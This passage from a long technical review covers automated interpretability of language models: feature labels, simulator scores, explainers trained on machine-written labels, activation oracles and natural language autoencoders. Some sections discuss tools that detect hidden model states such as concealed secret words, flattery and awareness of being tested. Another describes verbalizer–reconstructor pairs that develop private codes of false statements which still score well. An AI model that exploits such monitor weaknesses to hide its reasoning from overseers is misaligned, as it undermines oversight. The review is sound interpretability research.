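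The hospital label would pass most of these controls. It predicts the feature's activations much better than no label, and better than most other features' labels, because it carries information about when the feature fires on ordinary text. The controls can show that a score depends on the label, but not that the label describes the rule correctly.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

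A control for the whole procedure is to apply it to a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with the Pythia language models, from 70 million to nearly 7 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of each trained model and of several random versions:

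| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Fully randomized | They replaced all weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
| Randomized except for token vectors | They kept the learned vectors that represent tokens at the input and output, and replaced the rest |
| Untrained | They used the model as it was before its first training step |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared |

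The evaluation used a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and was also the simulator in the fuzzing test. The score is the probability that the simulator ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The trained and random scores were further apart for small models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores separated trained from random one-layer networks.

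Many features of a random network probably follow a simple, real rule, which explains the result better than the idea that the explainer invented meanings for noise. In the three randomized versions, unlike the noise control, every appearance of the word "Friday" enters the network as the same vector. Random layers transform that vector, but it can remain detectable. Heap and colleagues show with a small artificial example that multiplying such inputs by a random matrix preserves their sparse structure, and they find some evidence that random networks may even strengthen it. An autoencoder can then learn a feature that fires on "Friday", and "the word Friday" is a faithful label for it.

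To check how simple the features were, they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If *pᵢ* is the share of the activity that falls on token *i*, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A feature that fires only on "Friday" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. The two kinds of network therefore had different features, but the average score did not reflect this.

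For features that respond to a single word, the rule people expect nearly always matches the feature's actual rule. A high average score may come largely from such features, so it is little evidence of how well an explainer handles difficult ones. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing against random networks and directly measuring how abstract features are. Reporting scores separately for low-entropy and high-entropy features would also help.

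Researchers could also read the labels. A random network has learned nothing about deception, so if an explainer labeled one of its features "deception" when the feature fired on the word "lie", the more abstract meaning would have come from the explainer. That label might well score highly with a simulator, since passages with the word "lie" are often about deception.

Heap and colleagues tested one family of models and used one model to write and score the labels, so other combinations might distinguish between the networks better. They don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned structure in trained models.

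### Readers with different assumptions

Shared assumptions are easier to detect with several simulator models. In the six-token example, the hospital label's score depended almost entirely on which simulator was used, and a gap that large between simulators would be a clear warning. Poché and colleagues recommend reporting each simulator model's results separately, because one of the four they compared, Llama 3.1 8B, showed a different pattern from the rest.

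Agreement is weaker evidence. The other three models came from different companies (Alibaba, Google and Microsoft), yet they gave the same answer about 85% of the time. Some of that agreement reflects correct answers, but models trained on much the same human text can also make the same mistakes. Changing the kind of model may not be enough either. For neurons in image networks, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the language model with SigLIP, which estimates how well a text fits an image. SigLIP works quite differently from GPT-4, but it also learned its word associations from material that people produced. Paulo and colleagues' *embedding* score uses a small model to measure how similar a label is to each text. This takes little compute, but it rewards similarity of topic, which the hospital label already has.

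A computer program would interpret an explanation without any associations. Atkinson and Feucht observe that many of the best-performing labels are extremely vague. They quote *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which suggests that it may be better to write explanations in something with exact rules, such as a programming language. For the hospital feature, the explainer could write a search pattern that matches a colon after a short phrase at the start of a line. The pattern would need no simulator model, and it would give the same result on a boat form as on an admission form.

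An explainer that had identified only the topic could also write a pattern, perhaps one that looks for "patient" and "ward". That pattern would miss every colon, and no reader could make up for this by interpreting it generously. However, programs of this kind can describe spelling, layout and particular words much more easily than meaning. A feature for sarcasm would still need a label in ordinary language and a reader that knows what sarcasm is.

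## Explainers trained on labels written by earlier models

An explainer that only follows a prompt can misuse the evidence in the passages it reads. Researchers can try to improve on this by training an explainer, and the easiest training data to get are labels that an earlier model has already written. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues trained explainers on such labels. Their explainers take the feature's direction as input, rather than passages, and answer with a label.

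### Training on a published label

Most of the experiments explain features of Llama-3.1-8B. The features come from Llama Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders, and each has a direction *v*, a list of 4,096 numbers. Every token enters the model as a list of the same length, so the software can put *v* where a token would normally go, in a question such as "What does *v* mean at layer 9?" A copy of Llama-3.1-8B then learns to answer with the feature's published label. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss

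$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, v, \ell)$$

where *w<sub>t</sub>* is token *t* of the label and ℓ is the layer. The loss is small when the explainer gives each token of the published label a high probability.

This step does not use the feature's activations. If the published label for the hospital feature were "hospital admissions and patient records", training would reward the explainer for those words and penalize it for "field names on a form".

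Suppose that for features with almost the same direction, the labeller writes "patient records" 70% of the time and "form fields" 30% of the time. The explainer's loss is lowest when it gives the two labels probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A perfectly trained explainer would therefore predict what the labeller writes, including its mistakes. The explainer can improve on the labels only if it falls short of this ideal or if researchers choose among its answers.

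### Where the labels came from

Li and colleagues define the target as the result of a search for the highest simulation score, but they took the labels for their experiments from Neuronpedia.

The pages for three of these features, in layers 9, 15 and 17, show no sign of such a search. According to the pages, GPT-4o-mini wrote the published labels at a bot's request. Neuronpedia lists no scores for the layer-15 label.

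Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page describes the method behind all three labels as OpenAI's 2023 method, adapted for newer models. Choi and colleagues found that this method's lists of tokens and activations led to lower-scoring labels than simple markers around the active tokens did.

The layer-9 feature fires on phrases like "rather than" and "not", according to Li and colleagues, but GPT-4o-mini labelled it "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". Neuronpedia shows a second label, from GPT-4.1 nano, about modeling and sampling in scientific or technical contexts. Both labels describe a technical subject and omit the contrast, much as the hospital label describes a topic and omits the layout. This is only one feature, and both labels came from the same prompt and the same company's models, but it shows that two labellers can make similar mistakes.

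The explainer trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels correctly labelled this feature "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", although GPT-4o-mini's own label for it was wrong.

### A student that outscores its teacher

Li and colleagues tested their explainers on 1,550 features left out of training. A judge model compared each new label with Neuronpedia's, and a simulator model used it to predict the feature's activations. Both scores are out of 100:

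| Source of the label | Match with Neuronpedia's label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Neuronpedia's own label | 100 | 43.3 |

The trained explainer did much better than copying the nearest feature's label, so it had learned something general about how directions relate to labels. But the first column measures agreement with the teacher's labels, including the mistaken ones.

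The researchers also read 100 answers that the judge model had scored 0. They attributed about 28% of these to ordinary explainer errors, about 44% to vague or wrong Neuronpedia labels, and the rest to judge errors or features that fire too rarely to describe easily. This is good evidence that the published labels contain many errors, but it can't show how often the explainer copied them, because a copied error would match the published label, get a high score and be left out of the sample.

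More surprisingly, the explainer's labels predicted activations slightly better than the labels it was trained on, with simulation scores of 45.1 and 43.3. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the published labels. GPT-4o-mini labelled each feature separately, and some of its mistakes were probably random. An explainer trained on thousands of features can learn the general pattern without those mistakes, just as a line fitted to scattered measurements can be more accurate than any one of them.

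The simulator model could also have produced the gain. It was also trained on Neuronpedia labels, so if GPT-4o-mini regularly gave colon features labels like "patient records", the simulator model would have learned to predict colons from that wording. An explainer that used such wording more consistently than GPT-4o-mini would score higher, although its labels would mislead anyone who took them literally.

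An experiment with two sets of labels could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have two different models label the same features, then train one explainer and one simulator model on each set. Using both simulator models, they would compare each explainer's score with that of the model that wrote its training labels. When the simulator model comes from the other set, the explainer's gain should stay about as large if averaging explains it, but shrink or disappear if it depends on wording that the explainer and its own simulator model share. The two sets would need to contain different systematic mistakes, since swapping simulator models would not expose a mistake common to both.

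### Transluce's neuron descriptions

Transluce's 2024 work is an earlier case of training on machine-written labels, and its simulator model had a larger role. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons from marked passages. A simulator model chose the best candidate for each neuron, and GPT-4o-mini was then trained on the chosen labels. The trained version wrote 25 candidates per neuron for a much larger set of neurons, and the best candidates for 8,000 of them became training data for a smaller explainer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

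Each student model improved on the model that wrote its training labels. The original GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 labels to match the best of 50 from the trained version, and the smaller Llama model scored slightly higher than the trained version. Real activations influenced the choice of every training label, which is an advantage over copying published labels. But the same kind of simulator model chose the training data and measured the improvement, and that simulator had itself been trained on labels from GPT-4o-mini.

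Choi and colleagues partly checked for this by using a simulator model with no such training. The machine-written labels still scored higher than an expert's, 0.38 to 0.34, and won on 65 of 100 neurons, down from 75. Shared wording therefore can't account for the whole lead, although it may have contributed. But the check compared the labels with an expert's, so it doesn't show how much each student improved on its teacher.

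### A test without a simulator model

In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer whose labels scored higher than the labels it was trained on, in a test that uses no simulator model. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which rescales a feature's direction and adds a fixed vector to it before passing it to the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the simplest version of the adapter has 4,097 trainable parameters.

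In the main test, a model reads a label and writes short conversations that fit it. The researchers then run these conversations through the target model and count how many activate the feature. On Llama-3.3-70B, the best adapter's labels succeeded 69.7% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the original labels.

One feature's original label was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 51 features shared. Only 2% of the conversations written from that label activated the feature, compared with 100% of those written from the adapter's label, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code". Pepper and colleagues chose this example for its contrast, but 30 of the 4,541 test features in a smaller model showed a similarly extreme improvement.

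Some of the average gain came from having several wordings to choose from. The adapter produced six candidates per feature, and adding five paraphrases of each original label raised the original labels' success rate from 50.0% to 60.4%. On another model, Gemma 2 9B, the paraphrased labels did as well as the adapter's, at about 39%.

These results support the averaging explanation, because a conversation's success depends on real activations. But the test can favor a label that follows expectations. A model asked to illustrate "hospital admissions and patient records" might write an admission form, and the hospital feature would fire on its colons. This would count as a success, and the test would never include a boat form.

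### Errors over several rounds of training

Averaging a model's labels, like averaging those of several human annotators, removes accidental errors but not an error that the labeller makes on every similar feature. Suppose a labeller has labelled 1,000 features, and a student gives each feature the most common label among five similar features. On 900 of the features, each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The other 100 are layout features, which the labeller always mistakes for topic features.

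On the 900, the student can be wrong only if at least three of the five labels are wrong. The probability of that is

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

Repeating the calculation with 0.058 in place of 0.2 gives about 0.002 for a second student trained on the first one's labels. On the layout features, all five labels contain the same mistake, so both students repeat it.

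| | Random errors | Systematic errors | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 180 | 100 | 720 |
| First student | 52 | 100 | 848 |
| Second student | 2 | 100 | 898 |

Accuracy rises from 72% to about 90%, while the share of errors that are systematic rises from 36% to 98%. The estimate for the second round is optimistic because the first student's errors on similar features would no longer be independent. But slower averaging would not help with the layout features.

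A systematic error can also become more common with each round. If the labeller made the same mistake on 60% of layout features and labelled the rest correctly, the same calculation would give an error rate of 68% after one round and 81% after two. Choosing labels by score between rounds, as Transluce did, could reverse this, but only if some candidate labels avoid the mistake and the simulator model scores them higher.

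Pepper and colleagues showed that an adapter can pick up a consistent trait from its training labels. They converted every training label to capital letters and trained a new adapter on the result. Of the new adapter's labels that did best in the selection round, 58% were in capitals, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary adapter. The new adapter still described individual features almost as accurately, with a success rate of 60.7% against 61.8%.

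Capital letters are harmless, and they appeared in every training label. A mistake confined to one kind of feature would be harder for the simplest adapter to learn, because that adapter applies the same adjustment to every direction. An explainer whose own weights change in training, as in Li and colleagues' work, has much more capacity to learn such a mistake.

### Why a model explains its own features better

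Li and colleagues also tested the *privileged access hypothesis*, which holds that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained for the same task. They trained several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives simulation scores for whole activation vectors from ordinary text, a kind of input the explainers had not trained on:

| Explainer | Match with Neuronpedia's label | Simulation score, features | Simulation score, whole activations |
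|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with aligned input | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained its own features better than Qwen3-8B explained them, and better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did without aligned input. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with very similar activations, explained them about as well. Having similar activations therefore seems to matter more than being the same model.

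The two versions of Llama-3.1-70B support this. The model's vectors have more dimensions than the target's, so it needs a linear map to convert the target's vectors to its own size. In the weaker version, this map started from random numbers. In the aligned version, the researchers first fitted the map so that the target's converted activations on a text resembled the larger model's own activations on that text. This step used no labels, yet it raised the simulation score on features to the level of the model that explained itself, though a gap remained on whole activations.

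An expectation-following explainer could show the same pattern. To predict what GPT-4o-mini would write about the hospital feature, an explainer must first detect from the vector that the feature relates to admission forms. A model with similar activations can do this more easily and then answer "patient records". A model that can't read the vector might answer "sports results" and get a lower score. The advantage shows that the explainer extracts information from the vector, but both kinds of explainer need that information.

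A better test would use only features whose published labels are known to be wrong. If Llama-3.1-8B led Qwen3-8B because it understood the features better, its labels should still predict the features' real activity better than Qwen3-8B's do. If it led because it was better at predicting what the labeller would write, it should repeat more of the published mistakes.

Researchers who claim that a model has privileged access to its own internals also need to check what an outsider could infer. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reexamined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise reports that explainers can pass standard tests of describing activations without access to the target model's internals.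 The feature test is less open to this shortcut because the explainer receives little besides the vector.

Studies disagree on whether models have an advantage in explaining their own behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behavior more than explanations from other model families, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models on the same data about both models' behavior and found no advantage for self-prediction.

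### Training on measured outcomes

Li and colleagues also trained explainers on questions that an experiment can answer. In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on one text and replace some of its activations with those from another text. For example, they might run the model on "Paris is the capital of", insert activations from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes from France to Italy. The explainer receives the first text, the inserted vector and its location, and must predict the result.

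The correct answer is what the target model did. If everyone expected the model's output to stay the same but it changed, the training target is "changed", and an explainer that predicted no change would be penalized.

An exact match requires the explainer to predict both whether the answer changes and what the answer is. For Qwen3-8B as the target model, the results were:

| Explainer | Exact match |
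|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the inserted vector | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with the inserted vector | 64.0% |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 5.0% to 64.0%, but most of this gain did not require the vector, because the explainer could infer much of the answer from the text and the location of the change. Qwen3-8B without the vector beat Llama-3.1-8B with it, so Qwen's advantage can't come mainly from reading the vector more easily. It may come from processing the text the same way as the target model. Training on measured answers keeps the explainer from copying a labeller's mistakes, but it doesn't ensure that the explainer uses the internal evidence.

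A simpler experiment tested predictions of whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change when a hint was removed. Training raised Qwen3-8B's exact-match rate from 8.9% to 83.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 58.1%.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens when such measurements go out of date. They trained a model to explain its original behavior, with a penalty for changing that behavior, but the behavior still changed slightly. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79% of the time in the hint task, although the model had been trained only to explain the old behavior. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behavior better.

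This student's explanations also matched the model's measured behavior better than its training data did, and the comparison involved no simulator model. Guo and colleagues found that replacing activations shifted the model's answers and its explanations together, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the explanations drew on the same computation as the answers, as a direct translator's would. But the training explanations had been true of the original model, so the result doesn't show that a model would correct labels that were systematically wrong from the start.

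Another way to obtain reliable targets is to create the behavior that the model must report. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a model to have known behaviors, such as downplaying medical problems, and used descriptions of those behaviors as training data. The researchers chose the behaviors themselves, so the descriptions don't depend on a labeller's guess. The descriptions may still be incomplete, because fine-tuning can change a model in unintended ways.

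## Explainers that read activations directly

An explainer trained on another model's labels can inherit that model's mistakes, and descriptions of planted behaviors exist only for models that researchers have altered themselves. Some newer systems don't need either kind of training data. An *activation verbalizer* is a language model that takes an activation vector as input and describes it in text, and researchers can train one without any existing description of what the vector means.

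Most of these systems describe whole activations, not single features. A feature label is a claim about when one feature fires across many texts, while a verbalizer describes the model's state at one token, where many features are active. At the colon after "Ward" on an admission form, that state might include the layout of the form, the medical topic and a prediction that a ward's name comes next. "A hospital form with a field to fill in" could be a true description of this state, even though "hospital admissions" is the wrong label for the feature that fires on the colon.

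The human simulator problem takes a different form when an explainer describes a whole activation. Human expectation is then what someone reading the text would assume the model is representing. That assumption will often be right, but it fails when the activation contains something the text doesn't reveal, for example if the model represents the admission form as part of a test. A verbalizer that follows human expectation would describe the form and omit the test, which a faithful verbalizer would mention.

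### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning copies of the target models. The prompt names a layer, contains a placeholder token for each activation, and asks a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the software adds the activation *v* to the oracle's own early-layer state *h*, after rescaling *v* to the length of *h*:

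$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions that the target model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle had to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

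Nobody rates descriptions in this training, but the correct answers are mostly facts about the text. Suppose the target model reads a false statement and represents it as true. Training would penalize an oracle that reported this representation by answering "true", and reward one that recovered the statement from the activations, checked it against its own knowledge, and answered "false". Whenever the model's representation differs from the dataset's answer, training therefore favors an answer that ignores what the model represents, much as mistaken training answers favor the human simulator.

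Even so, the oracles found information that was absent from the text. Karvonen and colleagues applied them, without further training, to fine-tuned copies of the target models. Twenty of these copies were trained to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Given activations from prompts that did not contain the word, an oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

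Another test used models fine-tuned on facts about 100 fictional people. The oracle received only the activations from "My name is" followed by a person's name, and had to answer questions about that person, such as their favorite food. The oracles had never trained on these facts, so they could not have answered from memory. On the open models, oracle training raised accuracy from about 5% to 14%. Accuracy reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, though the kind of oracle training made no clear difference there.

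Most answers on these two tests were still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles were not trained to express uncertainty and often answer even when their confidence is low.

### Paraphrasing the text, or answering from general knowledge

An oracle can also answer correctly by recovering the nearby text and answering from it. Researchers call this *text inversion*, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as the usual objection to any method that reads activations in natural language. The person asking already has the text, so they learn nothing new about the model from such an answer.

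Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined two earlier verbalization methods, using questions such as which currency a country uses. One method trained a verbalizer to answer from activations. The researchers compared this verbalizer with an ordinary copy of the same model that received only the text and the question. Both averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B, but with Ministral 8B the verbalizer scored 61% and the ordinary copy 68%.

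They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. This method did about as well as the verbalizer on most of the six kinds of question. A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that the verbalizer does more than text inversion, though the result doesn't prove that it works that way.

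In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer and the target model different knowledge, and the verbalizer often answered from its own knowledge rather than the target model's. For instance, if the target model had learned that a fictional Alice comes from Peru, the verbalizer might name a country it associates with the name Alice. That answer would be expectation-following even though no person had rated the verbalizer's work.

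Giving an explainer activations from identical words in different contexts can test whether it uses more than the words themselves. In one test, researchers took neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from Qwen3-32B's answers to problems, some of which lacked necessary information. An oracle received activations from the same words in both settings and had to judge whether information was missing. It made the same judgment in 53 of 54 cases. But this may be because Qwen3-32B's activations didn't encode that information was missing.

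Yes-or-no verdicts can also make an oracle look worse than it is. When a smaller oracle judged whether a model was flattering its user, its answers were right only half the time. But its probability of answering "yes" was higher for a flattering case than for a non-flattering one 83% of the time. The oracle had relevant information but strongly favored one answer.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

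*Natural language autoencoders* do away with the questions and answers. Researchers at Anthropic presented the method in May 2026, and another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at a closely related one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a process with the following steps:

1. The target model reads a text, and the software records its activation *h* at one token in one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network.
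2. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the target model, receives *h* in place of one token in its prompt. It writes a description *z* of less than 500 tokens.
3. The *reconstructor* is another copy of the target model, cut off after the chosen layer. It reads *z*, without the original text or *h*, and outputs a vector *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

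The verbalizer's reward for a description is the negative squared distance between the two vectors, −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass directly through the discrete choice of words. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that score better than the others more likely.

The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*:

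$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h-\hat h\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing *h̄* every time gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions gave an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because a language model has never received one of its own later activations in place of a word. In some early runs, the text stayed garbled while the FVE rose, because the reconstructor had learned to decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe each truncated text. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's description from the activation at the cut, and the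 reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. The FVE after this stage is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

During the reinforcement stage, a penalty then keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it has learned. In simplified form, the verbalizer maximizes

$$-\|h-\hat h\|^2 - \beta D$$

where *D* measures how far its word probabilities have moved since the warm start, and *β* sets how much that movement costs.

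### Where human expectation comes back in

The reconstruction error involves no human judgment, which makes it an advance on training with labels. If a state contains something unexpected, a description that captures it can lower the error, whether or not anyone would believe the description.

In the warm start, by contrast, Claude receives only the text, not the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ask it for the features a language model would use to predict the next words, and for what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. Claude's answer is an informed reader's guess about the model, which is how this section defined human expectation. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary documents rather than chats, partly because documents give Claude less opportunity to speculate about an assistant's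 motives.

The style penalty then discourages departures from these guesses. It is meant to keep the text readable, but it penalizes both changes that make the text less readable and changes that correct a mistaken way of describing models.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor are themselves a third source of expectation. Both start as copies of one language model, so they share many associations, as an explainer and a simulator model often do. If the verbalizer wrote only "hospital admissions", the reconstructor might fill in a printed form with colons. The reconstruction would then be close to the real activation even though the description left out the layout.

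All of this might matter little if reinforcement removed whatever was wrong with Claude's guesses.

### Starting from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested this in the summer of 2026. They trained several autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and varied only the descriptions used for the warm start. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also discusses the experiment.

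In one version, every description ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence, but fewer than 100 rounds of reinforcement, about 12% of the total, removed it completely. In another version, Claude added metaphors expressing affection for Carthage to the descriptions. These were harder to remove, but after 200 rounds only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage. Words that carry no information about the activation take up space in the description, so the reward discourages them.

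For a third version, Claude wrote descriptions that were deliberately implausible, such as an account of a book when the text was an advertisement. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the verbalizers' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and judged whether each was plausible given the text:

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement | Plausible claims after reinforcement |
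|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately implausible descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two verbalizers reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made plausible claims about ten times as often. Reinforcement made the bad descriptions slightly better and the ordinary ones considerably worse. A follow-up run that first trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text also ended at 0.67.

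The most likely explanation is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a small part of each description. Even when told to be implausible, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words strongly affect the activation at the last token. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the real topics in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to decode.

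Training therefore affects irrelevant additions and misleading descriptions differently. The Carthage sentence is like a random error, which training can average away. A wrong description that varies with the text, as "hospital admissions" would, can help reconstruction and so persist through training. This evidence comes from one small model trained on a fifth of the usual number of documents. Because the judge compared claims with the text, it could have marked a claim as implausible when it described something in the activation but absent from the text, though this can hardly account for more than 90% of claims.

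### Right themes and wrong details

Anthropic's larger autoencoders make fewer false claims, but they still make many. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model to extract claims about the text from the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder's descriptions and check them. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. Zhang and Turner give the rates as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the Joseon dynasty but falsely claimed that the text referred to a particular chronicle.

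These mistakes are like those of a reader who remembers what a page was about and fills in the rest from what such pages usually contain. To work around them, users can look for claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens, which Anthropic found are more likely to be true. Anthropic also found that deleting a true claim tends to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern is too noisy to check single claims. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

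In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and found that its descriptions conveyed the gist, but that the score depended little on their details. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and only about 2% of the 1,517 changes lowered the score noticeably. Paraphrasing a description also hardly mattered, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction.

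The 2% is a lower bound, because the method misses some real dependence. In a check where the topic was known to be in the activation, the method detected it only 28% of the time. But simple classifiers trained on the activations recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general topic. Most of the details were probably not in the activation in any readable form, so the verbalizer had to leave them out or invent them.

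Dingeto also found a stranger failure in small artificial models, where templates generated all the text, so the correct description of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed *private codes*, which are false statements that the reconstruction depends on. In an invented example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever a story contains a lamp, and the reconstructor might learn to turn "mirror" into the vector for a lamp. The reconstruction would then get an excellent score even though the description was false.

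Replacing the reconstructor with a separately trained one exposed these codes. The share of coded statements that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, but the reconstruction still depended on true statements. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, dependence on true statements would have fallen too.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders and found little evidence of them. Reordering the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence against codes made of ordinary false statements, since a French translation would still mention a mirror. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a test by Anurin that is closer to Dingeto's swap. When one public model's descriptions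 were given to another model's reconstructor, reconstruction worsened by the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement. Some of the gain was therefore specific to each pair, but much of it was not. Anurin also found that these public autoencoders act largely as summarizers of their input and rely heavily on invented quotations.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, substantially improved accuracy by adding a short final stage of training in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. But when they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, much like some feature labels that are rarely wrong because they claim very little.

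### Identifying a state without explaining it

A description could be free of invented details and still not explain the state it describes. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction rewards a description for *identifying* a state (giving enough information to pick it out) but not for *explaining* it (giving a true account of what it does in the model).

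Their example is a description with two parts. The first part links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second is the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part contains everything the reconstructor needs, the second can be true, missing or absurd (for example, that the model is estimating the reader's social class) without affecting the score. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, it improves the score by moving the vector closer to the target, and a false claim that moved the vector equally close would improve the score by the same amount.

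The claim about softening bad news is also the one that human expectations could most easily explain. Many people reading "unfortunately" would guess that the writer is being tactful, and a verbalizer trained on Claude's guesses about models has learned from many such inferences.

In Anthropic's deletion test, removing true claims hurt the score more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this order if the score measured closeness to the activation rather than truth, so the result may not answer the objection. The test also did not cover claims about what a state was for, because all the deleted claims concerned the text.

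Their argument is stronger against claims about a state's role than against claims about its content. If an activation contains a representation of being tested, mentioning it should improve the reconstruction. The size of the improvement depends on how much of the vector that representation accounts for, and important information may account for very little. Bazzani and Mossing found signs of this in Qwen3-8B. As training continued, the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or what method the model had used on a math problem, even while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that such information may be too small a part of the activation to be worth including in the description.

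Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to form hypotheses and then check them by other means, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. Šekrst and Geld reply that these other checks are scarcest for hidden goals and deception, where nobody knows the true answer and the tool is most needed. They propose separating statements that identify a state from statements about its role, and marking statements about its role as hypotheses until an experiment on the model has tested them.

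### Steering a model with an edited description

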